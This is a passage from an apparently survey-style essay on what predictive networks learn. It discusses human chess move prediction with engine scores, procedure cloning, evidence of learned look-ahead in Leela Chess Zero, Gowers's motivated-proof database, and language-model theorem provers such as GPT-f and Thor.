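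### Matilda: a human-move predictor with an engine's scores

*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) separates predicting human moves from searching ahead. A version of Maia-3 with 23 million parameters lists the 16 moves with the highest predicted probability. Even for players rated above 3000, this list includes the move the player made 99.7% of the time. The chess engine Stockfish then searches 14 half-moves ahead and scores each of the 16. A small second network takes these scores and Maia-3's predictions as input and adjusts the probabilities. Maia-3 stays fixed and the adjustments start at zero, so any improvement comes from what the second network learns.

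On blitz games by players rated above 3000, Matilda had an 18.5% lower loss than Maia-3 alone, and accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. With slower rapid games included, the loss fell from 1.165 to 0.910 nats, so the typical probability assigned to the player's move rose from about 31% to 40%. These figures come from 105 players, and Matilda predicted 91% of them better than Maia-3 alone did.

To find out whether the engine was responsible, Carlson trained two smaller versions on the same data, one with the engine's scores and one without. The version without them improved on Maia-3 by only about 0.5%. Adding the scores reduced the loss by a further 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900, 5.1% for those rated 2900 to 3000, and 9.6% above 3000. Scores from Lc0, an engine that works quite differently from Stockfish, reduced the loss by similar amounts below 3000 and by somewhat less above.

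So the improvement in these smaller versions came almost entirely from the engine's scores, not the extra training data. The full model had no matching version without the scores, so we can't say exactly how much of its 18.5% came from them.

The comparison also doesn't show that a network needs an external search to predict such players' moves. The second network receives a summary of Maia-3's internal state instead of the board, so the version without scores had little opportunity to learn to calculate. Maia-3 was also trained on few games at this level. All games rated above 2600 together had no more weight in its training than a single 100-point band below 2600. A large network trained on many more elite games might predict these moves better by itself.

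Carlson interprets the engine scores as a stand-in for the players' calculation, and points to positions where Maia-3's top prediction was a tactical mistake and the player chose the engine's move instead. The scores reduced the loss by 41% in those positions. But any model that shifts probability towards the engine's top move will predict better when the player chose that move and worse when the player chose another. Matilda's smaller version was about 4% worse when the player chose another move. The overall improvement is better evidence that engine scores help, because it includes both cases.

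A score gives the network a measure of how good a move is, which a strong player may judge by recognition as well as calculation. Matilda's advantage over Maia-3 was larger when players had less than ten seconds left (4.1%), and so little time to calculate, than when they had over a minute (2.6%). This may be partly because Maia-3's training left out moves made under time pressure.

### The missing scores below 2800

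Matilda's improvement almost disappears below 2800, at least in blitz. Carlson ran Stockfish on blitz positions only for players rated 2800 or more, whereas for rapid games he ran it for everyone above 2500. The drop in blitz therefore doesn't show that players below 2800 calculate too little for search to help predict their moves.

| Rating | Reduction in loss, blitz | Engine scores available in blitz | Reduction in loss, rapid (scores available throughout) |
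|---|---|---|---|
| 2700–2800 | 0.4% | No | 6.8% |
| 2800–2900 | 4.2% | Yes | 11.1% |
| 2900–3000 | 11.6% | Yes | 23.1% |
| Above 3000 | 18.5% | Yes | 32.3% |

The jump in blitz at 2800 therefore occurs where the engine's scores begin. The 0.4% below that rating is close to the 0.5% that the version without scores achieved for stronger players. The 0.4% is not evidence of how much players rated 2500 to 2800 calculate.

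The rapid games are uncertain evidence that scores help below 2800 too, because Maia-3 learned only from blitz. Part of the 6.8% reduction must come from adapting to slower games, and possibly most of it does. Between 2800 and 2900, where scores were available for both kinds of game, the reduction was 7 points larger in rapid than in blitz. If adaptation explains that difference, it could also explain the whole 6.8%.

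Other experiments suggest that scores would help in blitz below 2800. Search improved Allie's predictions for players rated 2300 and above, and it helped Jacob and colleagues predict players rated 1900, though both started from weaker predictors than Maia-3. The benefit is probably modest, since in the smaller versions it roughly halved with each step down in rating, from 9.6% to 5.1% to 2.3%, and another halving would leave about 1% between 2700 and 2800. Running Stockfish on a sample of those blitz positions would settle the question.

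### Players who may have used an engine

Engine scores would also predict the moves of someone secretly using an engine, which is a serious problem at the top of the online ratings. Before Carlson cleaned the data, accounts that Lichess had labeled as bots or flagged for breaking its rules supplied 76 to 98% of the moves in the sets of players rated above 3000. He removed all those accounts, but Lichess can't have caught everyone. Occasional engine help, which *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) studies, leaves fewer suspicious moves than constant use.

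Carlson's figures for well-known grandmasters give some reason for caution. An account that publicly belongs to Magnus Carlsen, rated about 3120, became 6.2% easier to predict, compared with an average of 21.9% for players above 3000 in blitz and rapid combined. Alireza Firouzja's and Daniil Dubov's accounts, both rated just above 2900, improved by 5.5% and 4.4%, compared with 12% for players at their level. We would expect smaller gains for players whose identity is known if some of the other accounts had help from an engine. The smaller gains could also be due to differences in style, or to chance, since the test contained only 373 of Carlsen's moves and 211 of Firouzja's.

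The larger improvement in rapid games fits either explanation, because a slower game gives a player more time both to calculate and to consult an engine.

However, undetected cheating can't be the only reason that search scores help predict moves. Carlson repeated the experiment in the board game Go with professional games from 2014 and 2015, before any program could beat the best professionals. Search scores reduced the loss by 1.8% on these games and by 2.2% on professional games from 2025, a difference that could be due to chance. So a search program's scores can help predict the moves of strong players who had no superhuman program to copy. The effect is much smaller than in chess, but the Go models had far less training data.

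The scores did not measurably improve predictions of Go amateurs' moves. Carlson takes this as a sign that only the strongest players calculate beyond what the human-move predictor already captures. But he used a more limited search for the amateurs' games, which scored only about a third of the candidate moves, so the comparison with professionals isn't fair.

### Procedure cloning: training on the expert's steps

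Matilda receives the results of another program's search, but a network can also learn to reproduce the search itself if its training data include the steps. *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning* (Yang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022) compared this approach with behavioral cloning, the usual form of imitation, in which a network learns to predict the expert's action directly from the situation.

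In procedure cloning, the network first predicts the expert's intermediate computations, one after another, and then the action:

P(x, a | s) = P(x₀ | s) · P(x₁ | x₀, s) · … · P(a | x, s)

Here s is the situation, a is the action, and x is the series of intermediate results x₀, x₁ and so on.

In their simplest test, the expert was a program that finds the shortest path through a maze. It explores outward from its current square, one step further each time, until it reaches the goal, then traces the path back to find its first move. The researchers saved a map of the explored squares after each step, and the network learned to predict each map from the one before. In a new maze, it generated the whole series of maps itself and used the last one to choose its move.

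With this training, the network reached the goal in 100% of tests on mazes it had never seen. Behavioral cloning succeeded almost every time on its training mazes but never on new ones when the mazes were large.

Procedure cloning has the advantage of both showing the network the steps and letting it compute for longer. A direct network has a fixed number of layers, while a procedure cloning network applies its layers again for each new map. Extra computation alone doesn't seem to be enough, since a value iteration network, which repeats a built-in planning computation but does not learn from the saved maps, also did poorly on new mazes. Showing the network the maps wasn't enough either. When it had to predict them as a side task, without using them to choose its move, it improved in small mazes but not in large ones.

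Procedure cloning helped less in a simulated task where two robot arms sweep particles into bowls, scoring 83.9% compared with 78.2% for the best earlier method. The only intermediate result was the point the arms should move to next, so there was much less hidden reasoning to learn.

The method also worked with a partial record of the steps. In a set of simplified Atari games, the expert chose its moves by tree search, and the full search was too complicated to save. Yang and colleagues kept only the best sequence of moves it found, and trained the network to predict the final position and then the moves leading to it, from last to first. This network did better than behavioral cloning when the games became harder or sometimes repeated the player's last action at random.

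*Thought Cloning* (2023) applied the same idea to thoughts in ordinary language, using artificial examples. An agent trained on both thoughts and actions did better on unfamiliar tasks than one trained on actions alone, even when the second agent could take internal steps of its own.

In all these experiments, somebody supplied the intermediate steps and chose how to represent them. Records of human games don't include such steps. An engine's search is easy to save, but it covers far more positions than a person considers, so a network trained to reproduce it would learn the engine's method rather than a grandmaster's.

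## Look-ahead inside chess networks

The networks in the procedure-cloning experiments learned from the saved steps of a search, but the network inside Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), the strongest chess engine built around a neural network, learns only from a search's results. This policy network turns a position into probabilities for the legal moves in one forward pass. The engine adds a search in tournaments, but a bot that ran a slightly smaller version of the network without search still reached ratings above 2600 on Lichess. The network might play this well by looking ahead, which here means using information about future moves inside its own layers.

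### Learning to predict a search

Leela's training games come from self-play with the search switched on. Starting from the current position, the search follows a path of moves until it reaches a position it has not evaluated yet. The network evaluates that position, and the search passes the result back along the path. At each step, it takes the move with the highest score under a rule that Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, give as

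Q + c · P · √N_all / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average evaluation of the positions reached through that move, P is the network's probability for it, N is the number of times the search has visited it, and N_all is the total number of visits to all the moves. The constant c sets how much the search explores.

Suppose c is 2 and the search has made 100 visits. A quiet move with P = 0.6, Q = 0.10 and 80 visits scores 0.25. A queen sacrifice with P = 0.1, Q = 0.30 and 4 visits scores 0.70, so it gets the next visit. If its Q stays high, the sacrifice might end up with 744 of 800 visits, even though the network initially gave it a probability of only 10%.

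The network then learns to predict each move's share of the visits, in this case 0.93 for the sacrifice. The target omits the reasoning that produced it, a search through hundreds of positions.

Visit counts are a cleaner target than human games. They give a share for every legal move and come from the same procedure each time, whereas a human game records only one player's choice. Networks that predict human moves may still compute more when they imitate stronger players. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that in Maia, one such network, the layers that matter most for knight forks (a knight attacking two pieces at once) lie deeper when the rating setting is higher.

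In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a different target, Stockfish's evaluations of every legal move in 530 million positions, about 15 billion in all. To choose a move, the network evaluates each legal move separately and takes the best. The largest version, with 270 million parameters, reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess without any search during play. That is grandmaster level, though the label is disputable because the same system rated only 2299 in a tournament against other programs. Neither playing strength nor accuracy at predicting human moves can show whether a network looks ahead.

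### Three tests for future moves

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the internals of a Leela network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. The network treats each of the 64 squares as a token and scores a move using only the final states of the move's starting and ending squares. The researchers guessed that the network would also store information about future moves on the squares those moves involve.

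In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black must capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate with a rook on h4. The knight move does not involve h4, but if the network looks ahead, what it represents at h4 should affect whether it plays that move.

The first test was patching. For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board, such as adding a pawn, that ruined the right move but barely affected the choice of a much weaker network. They then copied the network's internal state for one square from the altered run into the original run and measured the effect on the log odds of the right move, ln(p / (1 − p)). Patching the target square of the third move (h4 in the example) in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would take a probability from 50% to 13%. The most influential square in each puzzle, excluding that one, the first move's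 target and the altered square, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would take 50% to 37%.

Next, the researchers looked at attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between squares. One head in layer 12 often passes information from the target square of the third move to the target square of the first. The researchers set this connection, one of about 1.5 million in the network, to zero. The log odds fell by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

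Other heads follow the way pieces move. Jenner and colleagues found 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. Such heads could compute what a piece would do after a future move. In puzzles that continue past the third move, the researchers blocked information leaving that move's target square, but only in the heads for the piece that would be there. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

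The last test used a probe that was given the first move's target square and predicted the target square of the player's next move with 92% accuracy. A probe on a copy of the network with random weights reached 15%.

### What the choice of puzzles limits

The researchers kept 22,500 of 900,000 Lichess puzzles. They dropped a puzzle if the weak network gave any move the player had to find a probability above 10%, or if Leela gave any of those moves a probability below 50%. They also required that the opponent's reply be easy to predict. The results therefore apply to difficult positions that Leela solves and where one line is nearly forced. The 92% accuracy depends on the predictable reply, since nobody can predict a player's next move if the opponent has several good replies.

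The filter also favored sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, up from 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece that just moved there. The effects were weaker in the other 17%, where the connection in layer 12 mattered less than the rest of its head.

Patching the square of the opponent's reply has no comparable effect, which is odd because a line of play depends on that reply. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies may be too obvious to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look any worse. The second explanation seems plausible, since a sacrifice looks at least as good if the opponent misses the best answer.

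*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to longer lines in the same network. Patching the target square of the fifth move, the player's third, still changed the choice of first move in most types of puzzle. A probe could predict the seventh move better than chance, but with low accuracy. The head in layer 12 also carried information back from the fifth move, mainly when the opponent had just captured on the square the player had moved to. This head mattered more in lines that end in checkmate, and a second head in the same layer mattered more in other lines.

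Cruz concedes that these results can't separate planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network trained on thousands of knight sacrifices followed by a rook mate could store the whole sequence as one pattern, much as a master's templates may include a plan. Its state at h4 would then matter even if it calculated nothing. The strong dependence on the type of puzzle fits this reading. But the same head does the same job at different points in a line, and the rook heads work for a rook on any square, so these parts can handle positions that no stored sequence covers. Most likely the network does some of both, and familiar tactical shapes determine which short lines it works out.

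### Solutions that the last layer overrides

A network may look ahead and still not base its move on the result. Sandmann and colleagues read the same network's preferred move after every layer by switching off the contributions of all later layers. In a tournament among the layers, the moves preferred after layer 10 earned a rating of about 1080, compared with 1670 after the second-to-last layer and 2268 for the full network.

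In many puzzles, an intermediate layer preferred the right move but the full network did not. The researchers call these forgotten puzzles. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. The filters make forgotten puzzles look more common than they are. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the paper's figures imply that about 450 were forgotten, which is about 40% of those the network failed to solve.

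Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three tests on these positions to check whether look-ahead had failed in them. The third move's target square again had an unusually large effect, and cutting the connection in layer 12 again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of puzzles. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on the solved puzzles. By the researchers' criterion, look-ahead was present in 86% of the forgotten puzzles they could patch.

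The presence of look-ahead doesn't prove that it produced the right move in the intermediate layers. Most solutions in this set are checks or captures, and the early and middle layers favor aggressive moves, so some of those layers may have ranked the right move first only because it was aggressive. The researchers therefore took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the second-to-last layer ranked the right move first. Cutting the layer-12 connection removed that move from first place in 30% of them, compared with 6% for a control connection. Cutting a similar connection in the next layer as well raised this to 44%. These figures are lower bounds on how often the ranking depended on look-ahead, because the information can travel by other routes, but they leave more than half of the cases unexplained.

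The network's other output, the value head, estimates the chances of a win, draw or loss. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head rated the position after the right move above the position after the move the network chose. So the network could usually identify the better position when given both to evaluate.

### Why the researchers blame caution

The mistakes go mostly in one direction. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87% require a sacrifice, and in 68% the network played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues measured this tendency with formulas from an old version of Stockfish, which score features such as king safety and threats. For each layer they calculated

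Δc = Σ π(m) · [c(after m) − c(before m)]

where π(m) is the layer's probability for move m and c is the score for one feature. This is how much the feature would change on average if the layer chose the move. The late layers increasingly favored moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

To test whether this caution causes the errors, they added a vector to the network's states at the second-to-last layer that made it respond less to the opponent's threats. The share of general puzzles it solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, far more than with random vectors. With the same setting, it solved 71.7% of the separate set of forgotten puzzles.

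However, the intervention did more than remove an override. In the general set, it also led the network to solve 34% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, and to fail 129 that it had been getting right. Making a network more aggressive should help on these puzzles, because the winning move is often a sacrifice or a check. The result is good evidence that caution affects the final choice, but weaker evidence that the network had already found the solution to every puzzle the intervention recovered.

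*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines a position in which a larger Leela network makes a similar mistake. White can checkmate immediately by taking a pawn with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of 29% and a safer pawn capture 36%. Switching off a feature that detects White's own pawn in front of the king raised the probability of the checkmate to 91%. The researchers attribute the error to too much weight on defense.

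The training target is not the cause. Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's self-play search on each puzzle to find what the target would have been, then compared that target with the output of the last two layers.

| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Share of search visits on the right move (mean) | 93.1% | 95.3% |
| Probability after the second-to-last layer (median) | 26% | 47% |
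| Probability after the last layer (median) | 16% | 80% |
| Loss after the second-to-last layer | 1.72 nats | 1.03 nats |
| Loss after the last layer | 2.22 nats | 0.52 nats |

The last layer raises the loss by about 0.5 nats on the forgotten puzzles and lowers it by the same amount on the solved ones, which are almost three times as numerous, so it reduces the average loss even across these unusually sharp positions. Some of this contrast arises because the researchers sorted the puzzles by whether the last layer got them right. But it helps explain how the last layer's caution can persist through training. Caution is correct in most positions, and positions like the forgotten puzzles probably never came up in the training games. As with the partial rules in arithmetic, a method that usually lowers the loss can outweigh a better one where they disagree.

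### What copying a search leaves unlearned

*Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) argues that training a network to predict a search's visit counts prepares it poorly to play without search. Visit counts are only a rough guide to which move wins when no search will follow. The training positions also come from games played with search, while a network playing on its own makes different mistakes and reaches different positions.

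They started from the same network that Lin and colleagues used and trained it further on games against itself without search, rewarding it for game results. After about 2,000 training steps, accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%. Playing strength rose by 12 to 17 Elo points in the versions that used their method, barely more than the margin of error.

Before this training, the network's accuracy fell steeply with the length of a forced checkmate.

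| Moves to checkmate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole line correct | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |

Accuracy falls on longer mates partly because the network must find every move. The first move of a mate in five leaves a mate in four. If that is about as hard as other mates in four, the network finds the first move of a mate in five about 75% of the time (58.0 / 77.2), compared with 94% for a mate in three. So most of the decline comes from having to look further ahead rather than from having more moves to find. The extra training raised accuracy on mates in four to 81%.

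The further training mainly corrected near misses. Where the original network had played a wrong move, the right one was its second choice in 71% of cases. The training corrected about 41% of the errors in which the right move had started with a probability above 0.3, and none of the 390 in which it had started below 0.05. Miłosz and colleagues suspect that in some of the near misses, the last layer had overridden the right move. Their results show that the network got better at choosing among moves it already rated highly, with little sign that it learned to find moves it had missed entirely.

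They also trained a copy directly on puzzle solutions. It solved 96.8% of puzzles it had not seen, but its playing strength fell by 258 Elo points. Every puzzle contains a winning tactic, and knowing that one exists makes it much easier to find. In a game, a player who looks for one on every move will often attack when there is nothing to find. For the same reason, Sandmann's less cautious network would not necessarily play better games.

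### Look-ahead is less than search

Jenner and colleagues tested whether the network uses future moves from a single line of play, which is all that look-ahead requires. A search also explores alternative lines, compares the resulting positions, and spends more effort when the comparison is close.

Some evidence suggests that the network compares lines. Cruz collected 609 puzzles in which it gave about equal probability to two first moves with different follow-ups. Patching the follow-up square of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other, as we would expect if the follow-ups affect how it rates the first moves. Lin and colleagues found that the network's top two moves depend on largely separate internal features. Of the 100 most influential features for each move, the two moves shared only about 13 on average. The network therefore seems to assess several moves side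 by side and compare their scores at the end.

Nobody has shown that the network does the rest of what a search does. It has a fixed 15 layers, so it can't return to a promising line for a closer look. Leela's search can keep going, and even a small amount of search helps. When Sandmann and colleagues let the engine evaluate up to 8 positions before moving, it found the right first move in 54% of the forgotten puzzles. That rose to 92% with 128 positions and 98% with 800.

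The search succeeds by making the move and evaluating the resulting position. On average, the value head gave the player a 22% chance of winning at the start of a forgotten puzzle and a 76% chance after the right move. The network's own look-ahead had picked up parts of the winning line, but its estimate for the starting position hardly reflected that line's outcome.

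## What written proofs omit and how the next step is predicted

A written proof, like the record of a chess game, shows what its author settled on but little of how the author got there. It leaves out some logical steps. The textbook line about n² − 1, for example, skips the factoring, which a reader can supply. Many proofs also leave out the motive for a step, meaning what made the author think of trying it, so a reader can verify every line without learning how anyone found the proof.

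### Steps that come from nowhere

The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers argues in *Creating a database of motivated proofs* (2025) that papers and even textbooks are full of unexplained steps, which he calls rabbits out of a hat. A definition or lemma (an intermediate result) appears without warning and turns out to be useful only much later. Authors rarely mention their failed guesses, or how they worked out why each one failed and changed it.

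Gowers (2022), in *What library reasoning is acceptable in a motivated proof?*, discusses an example that uses the Baire category theorem. The theorem is that in a space without gaps, such as the real line, any sequence of open, dense sets has a point in common. A set is open if every point in it has some space around it that is also in the set, and dense if it comes arbitrarily close to every point of the whole space.

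Gowers describes the example in general terms, but a simple case is the proof that no infinite list a₁, a₂, a₃, … contains every real number. A textbook might put it like this:

*For each n, let Uₙ be the set of real numbers other than aₙ. Each Uₙ is open and dense. By the Baire category theorem, some number belongs to every Uₙ, so it is not on the list.*

The proof is correct, but it gives no reason for defining Uₙ or for thinking of Baire's theorem. The missing thought starts from the form of the problem. Write P(n, x) for "x differs from aₙ". Then compare two statements:

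- ∀n ∃x P(n, x): for each n, some x works.
- ∃x ∀n P(n, x): a single x works for every n.

The first is trivial, because x can depend on n. We have to prove the second, so we want a way to turn a statement that is true for each n separately into one that holds for all n at once. An experienced mathematician knows that this is often possible if, for each n, P(n, x) holds for almost all x, not just some.

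"Almost all" can mean that the exceptions have total length zero, or that the values of x that work form an open, dense set. Gowers suggests checking which meaning fits the problem. Strict inequalities in P(n, x), for instance, are a hint that the sets are open. Someone who has got this far will define Uₙ without needing any inspiration.

A model that reads "For each n, let" has to predict the definition that follows before the text names the theorem. It might do so by inferring that the proof's author wants to find a single x. It might also have learned from many proofs to expect Baire's theorem when there is a sequence of conditions on a complete space, and many mathematicians probably think of the theorem that way too.

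Gowers found the wish hard to make precise. A reader can't tell from the formula alone that replacing "some x for all n" with "almost all x for each n" is progress, and has to know already that the change tends to help. He considered adding such rules of thumb to a prover's library of known results. This could become cheating if a new rule were added for every unmotivated step, but he thought a student who asked how anyone came up with Baire's theorem would find this rule a convincing explanation.

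### A database of motivated proofs

*Towards a database of motivated proofs* (Gowers, 2026) defines a motivated proof as a presentation that makes clear where the ideas come from. *Data for Mathematical Copilots* (2024) traces the notion to George Pólya in 1949 and calls for training data on how mathematicians find proofs. Gowers's group is building a database of such proofs with a grant from Renaissance Philanthropy's AI for Math Fund.

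Gowers's reason is that the wrong kind of data has held back AI for mathematics more than a shortage of data has. Published proofs make it look as if mathematicians guess an object and then check that it works. When Gowers gave language models problems that were too hard for them, they often imitated this style, producing an object and then a faulty argument that it worked. He argues that statistical training has no easy way to penalize a wrong object, because it looks much like a right one on the page. Answer-first text presents the same difficulty, since here too the object comes before the argument that justifies it.

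Asking mathematicians to write down how they found their proofs would not be enough, because people can forget where an idea came from within seconds, and an idea that seems obvious to one person may not be obvious to another. So the project's platform does not let contributors type in formulas. In Lean, a program for writing and checking proofs, someone who has to show that an object with a certain property exists can type in the right object. On the platform, they have to produce it from expressions already on the screen, or try an extreme or very simple case. They can also leave the object undetermined, carry on with the proof, and note which properties it turns out to need.

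Contributors may bring in a known theorem only if it is an obvious one to try. Gowers's rule of thumb is that a theorem is obvious if it is among the first things ChatGPT suggests when the prompt doesn't give it away. When he asked how to show that a function on the real numbers takes the value 1 somewhere, its second suggestion was the intermediate value theorem, a standard tool for this. The project thus uses a text predictor to decide which steps need explaining. Gowers acknowledges that the rule fails if the model makes a surprising suggestion that happens to work. Such suggestions must become more common as models improve.

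The initial target is about 1,000 proofs by September 2027. In March 2026 the group had a working prototype that still lacked many features.

Gowers also predicted in 2025 that current approaches would level off at problems that experts find fairly straightforward, but he was wrong within a year. In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems, including the first construction of a non-sofic group. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) calls the results extraordinarily impressive. He still guesses that the models do best where they can try many ideas until one works, and mentions experts who were amazed at first but then found the approach less novel than they had thought.

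The forecast failed, but published proofs may still be poor training data. OpenAI's models also learn from rewards and write long reasoning before they answer, which may have made up for what the proofs lack. Readers complain that the models' own proofs don't include enough explanation. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, mentions a concern that the proofs OpenAI released provide no insight. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit that used to go to new proofs.

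### A short proof in Lean

Proof assistants such as Lean make predicting a proof a well-defined task. The user writes a series of tactics, which are commands that each advance the proof. Before each tactic, Lean displays the proof state, which lists the available hypotheses and the goals still to prove. The model receives this state and predicts the next tactic.

*Proof Artifact Co-Training for Theorem Proving with Language Models* (Han, Rute and colleagues, 2021) gives as an example a four-tactic proof of Peirce's law, ((P → Q) → P) → P, where the arrow means "implies".

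| Current goal | Author's tactic | Effect | What it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ((P → Q) → P) → P | `apply or.elim (em P)` | Splits the proof into two cases, P true and P false | An idea |
| Case P true: P → ((P → Q) → P) → P | `intros h _` | Assumes both hypotheses and names the first one h | Routine |
| P, given h | `exact h` | Finishes the case, since h is P | Routine |
| Case P false: ¬P → ((P → Q) → P) → P | `tauto!` | Finishes the case by an automatic search | Routine to write |

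The first tactic requires an idea, because nothing in the goal mentions cases. The idea is small, and a logician would try it at once.

The main argument is in the last case, where P is assumed false. Then "P implies Q" is true, because a false statement implies anything. The hypothesis (P → Q) → P therefore gives P, which contradicts the assumption. The written proof omits these steps because `tauto!` carries out the logic automatically.

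To prove a theorem by itself, the model generates several tactics for the first state, and Lean runs each one. The search program discards tactics that cause errors and queues the states the others produce. It then takes the most promising state, gets more tactics from the model, and repeats the process until no goals remain or time runs out. Han and colleagues allowed up to 512 rounds and ten minutes per theorem.

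A search like this can find the right tactic even if the model gives it a low probability. If that probability is 5% and the program draws 32 suggestions, the tactic will appear at least once 81% of the time. This is what Gowers calls guess and check, with a checker that doesn't make mistakes.

### GPT-f and the terms missing from the goal

Sutskever, who gave the detective illustration, had helped build one of the first language models for this task. *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) presents GPT-f, which writes proofs in a system called Metamath. Each step of a Metamath proof applies a known theorem by substituting expressions for its variables.

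Their example is a proof that 3 + 2 = 5. It uses the rule that if A = B and B = C, then A = C. The goal fixes A as 3 + 2 and C as 5, but B could be anything. The proof in the Metamath library uses 4 + 1 for B, which leaves two new goals, 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5. The second is true because Metamath defines 5 as 4 + 1.

The expression 4 + 1 does not appear in the original goal, and infinitely many others would also make both equations true. Older provers had trouble inventing such terms, while a language model can write any expression one token at a time. GPT-f could predict 4 + 1 by anticipating that the definition of 5 would prove one of the new goals, or it could have learned that proofs about small numbers tend to follow this pattern.

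GPT-f was trained on about 3 million proof steps from some 38,000 theorems. A version with about 700 million parameters proved 56.2% of the theorems in a test set, compared with 21.2% for the best earlier system. This rate counts whole proofs, so it doesn't show how often an invented term was the hard part. Repeated guessing also helped, since on a separate set of theorems the model proved 42.9% with two attempts at each and 56.5% with 32.

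Here too, the average loss is not very informative. Training a model of this size on web pages and mathematical text before the proofs raised its success rate from 31.6% to 42.6%, but according to the paper's figures, the loss on unseen proof steps fell only from 0.039 to 0.024 nats per token. Most tokens in a Metamath step are probably easy to predict, because they copy parts of the goal.

### The proof-step objective

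Han and colleagues applied the same task to Lean. For each tactic in Lean's libraries, they recorded the tactic and the proof state before it, which gave them about 128,000 pairs. The model learns to predict the tactic from the state, which they call the proofstep objective. The pairs don't include the author's reason for choosing the tactic.

A model trained on general and mathematical text and then on these pairs proved 32% of 3,071 theorems it had not seen. After running a proof, Lean stores a proof term, which spells out the logical steps that tactics such as `tauto!` find by searching. The researchers used proof terms to make about 21 million more training examples, in which the model had to fill in missing pieces of a proof term, predict the next lemma, or do a similar task. With this added training, the success rate rose to 48%.

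Some of the gain may have come from more varied data, which keeps a model from memorizing a small set of tactics. But a standard technique against memorization raised the rate only to 34%, so the content of the proof terms probably also helped. Proof terms restore the logical steps that tactics hide, but not the motives for those steps. Even a complete formal proof that uses Baire's theorem can omit the reason for using it, which is the wish for a single x.

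### Choosing from 200,000 theorems

Many proof steps depend on facts from a library, and picking the right ones is called premise selection. *Thor* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studied it in the proof assistant Isabelle, whose main archive had more than 200,000 theorems. The model had 700 million parameters and could not memorize that many theorems. It also could not read a list of candidates, because 300 facts with their definitions can run to well over 10,000 characters, more than standard models could then take in.

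Only 1.9% of the model's generated steps that involved premise selection advanced the proof, compared with 28.2% of those that used no premises. Steps that need premises may also be harder in other ways, so the difficulty of choosing premises may not explain the whole gap.

Jiang and colleagues used a hammer for this part of the work. A hammer is a program that sends the current goal and hundreds of possibly relevant facts to automated provers. If a prover finds a proof, the hammer rebuilds it in Isabelle from the facts the prover used. The language model alone proved 39.0% of the test theorems, and the hammer alone proved 25.7%. Counting every theorem that at least one of them proved alone, the total was 48.8%. It rose to 57.0% when the model could call the hammer in the middle of a proof.

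Their example is the proof that √2 is irrational. A person writes the outline, including the equation 2b² = a² and the conclusion that a is even, and the hammer justifies each line. The finished proof supports "a is even" by citing two library facts about even powers and odd numbers, but it doesn't explain that a must be even because a² is even and the square of an odd number is odd.

In Thor's training data, a marker replaces the author's step wherever the hammer can prove the goal. The model therefore learns to recognize gaps that the hammer's search can fill, but not how to fill them.

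These systems are from an early stage of the field. Avigad (2026), in *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, calls recent progress in theorem proving astounding and notes that many mathematicians routinely ask ChatGPT and Claude for help with proofs. Some newer provers generate written reasoning between steps, including the one in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026).

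### Why matching the author's tactic is a poor test

The proof-step objective rewards a model for predicting the tactic the author typed, but a proof state usually allows many good tactics. *LLMSTEP* (Welleck and Saha, 2023) presents a tool that suggests tactics to Lean users and checks each one. In one example, three of the five suggestions finished the proof and the other two led to a new state without errors. As with chess moves, having several good choices limits how often any model can match the author, however well it understands the proof.

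A model's prediction can also be scored as wrong when it is better than the author's step. More than a third of the proofs that Han and colleagues' models found were shorter than the human versions, and GPT-f produced 23 shorter proofs that were accepted into the Metamath library. In the Peirce example, `tauto!` would very likely have proved the whole law at the start, but a model that suggested it there would not have matched the author's case split.

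A match also doesn't require much understanding. `tauto!` is a good prediction for almost any goal that follows by elementary logic, whatever the argument behind it, so the model only has to recognize the type of goal. Han and colleagues also ran a program that learns nothing and tries the same list of tactics in every state. It proved 9.9% of their test theorems and 21.8% of the theorems that people added to the library over the next five weeks.

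Authors also revise their proofs. Lean users can chain several tactics into one command, and Han and colleagues note that people usually write these chains by condensing longer proofs. The tactic a model has to predict may therefore differ from the one that first worked.

Counting finished proofs is fairer to the model because the proof assistant accepts any correct proof. But search and automated tactics also contribute to that count, so we need tests designed to show whether the network has grasped the idea of a proof.

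## Whether proof predictors learn the idea of a proof

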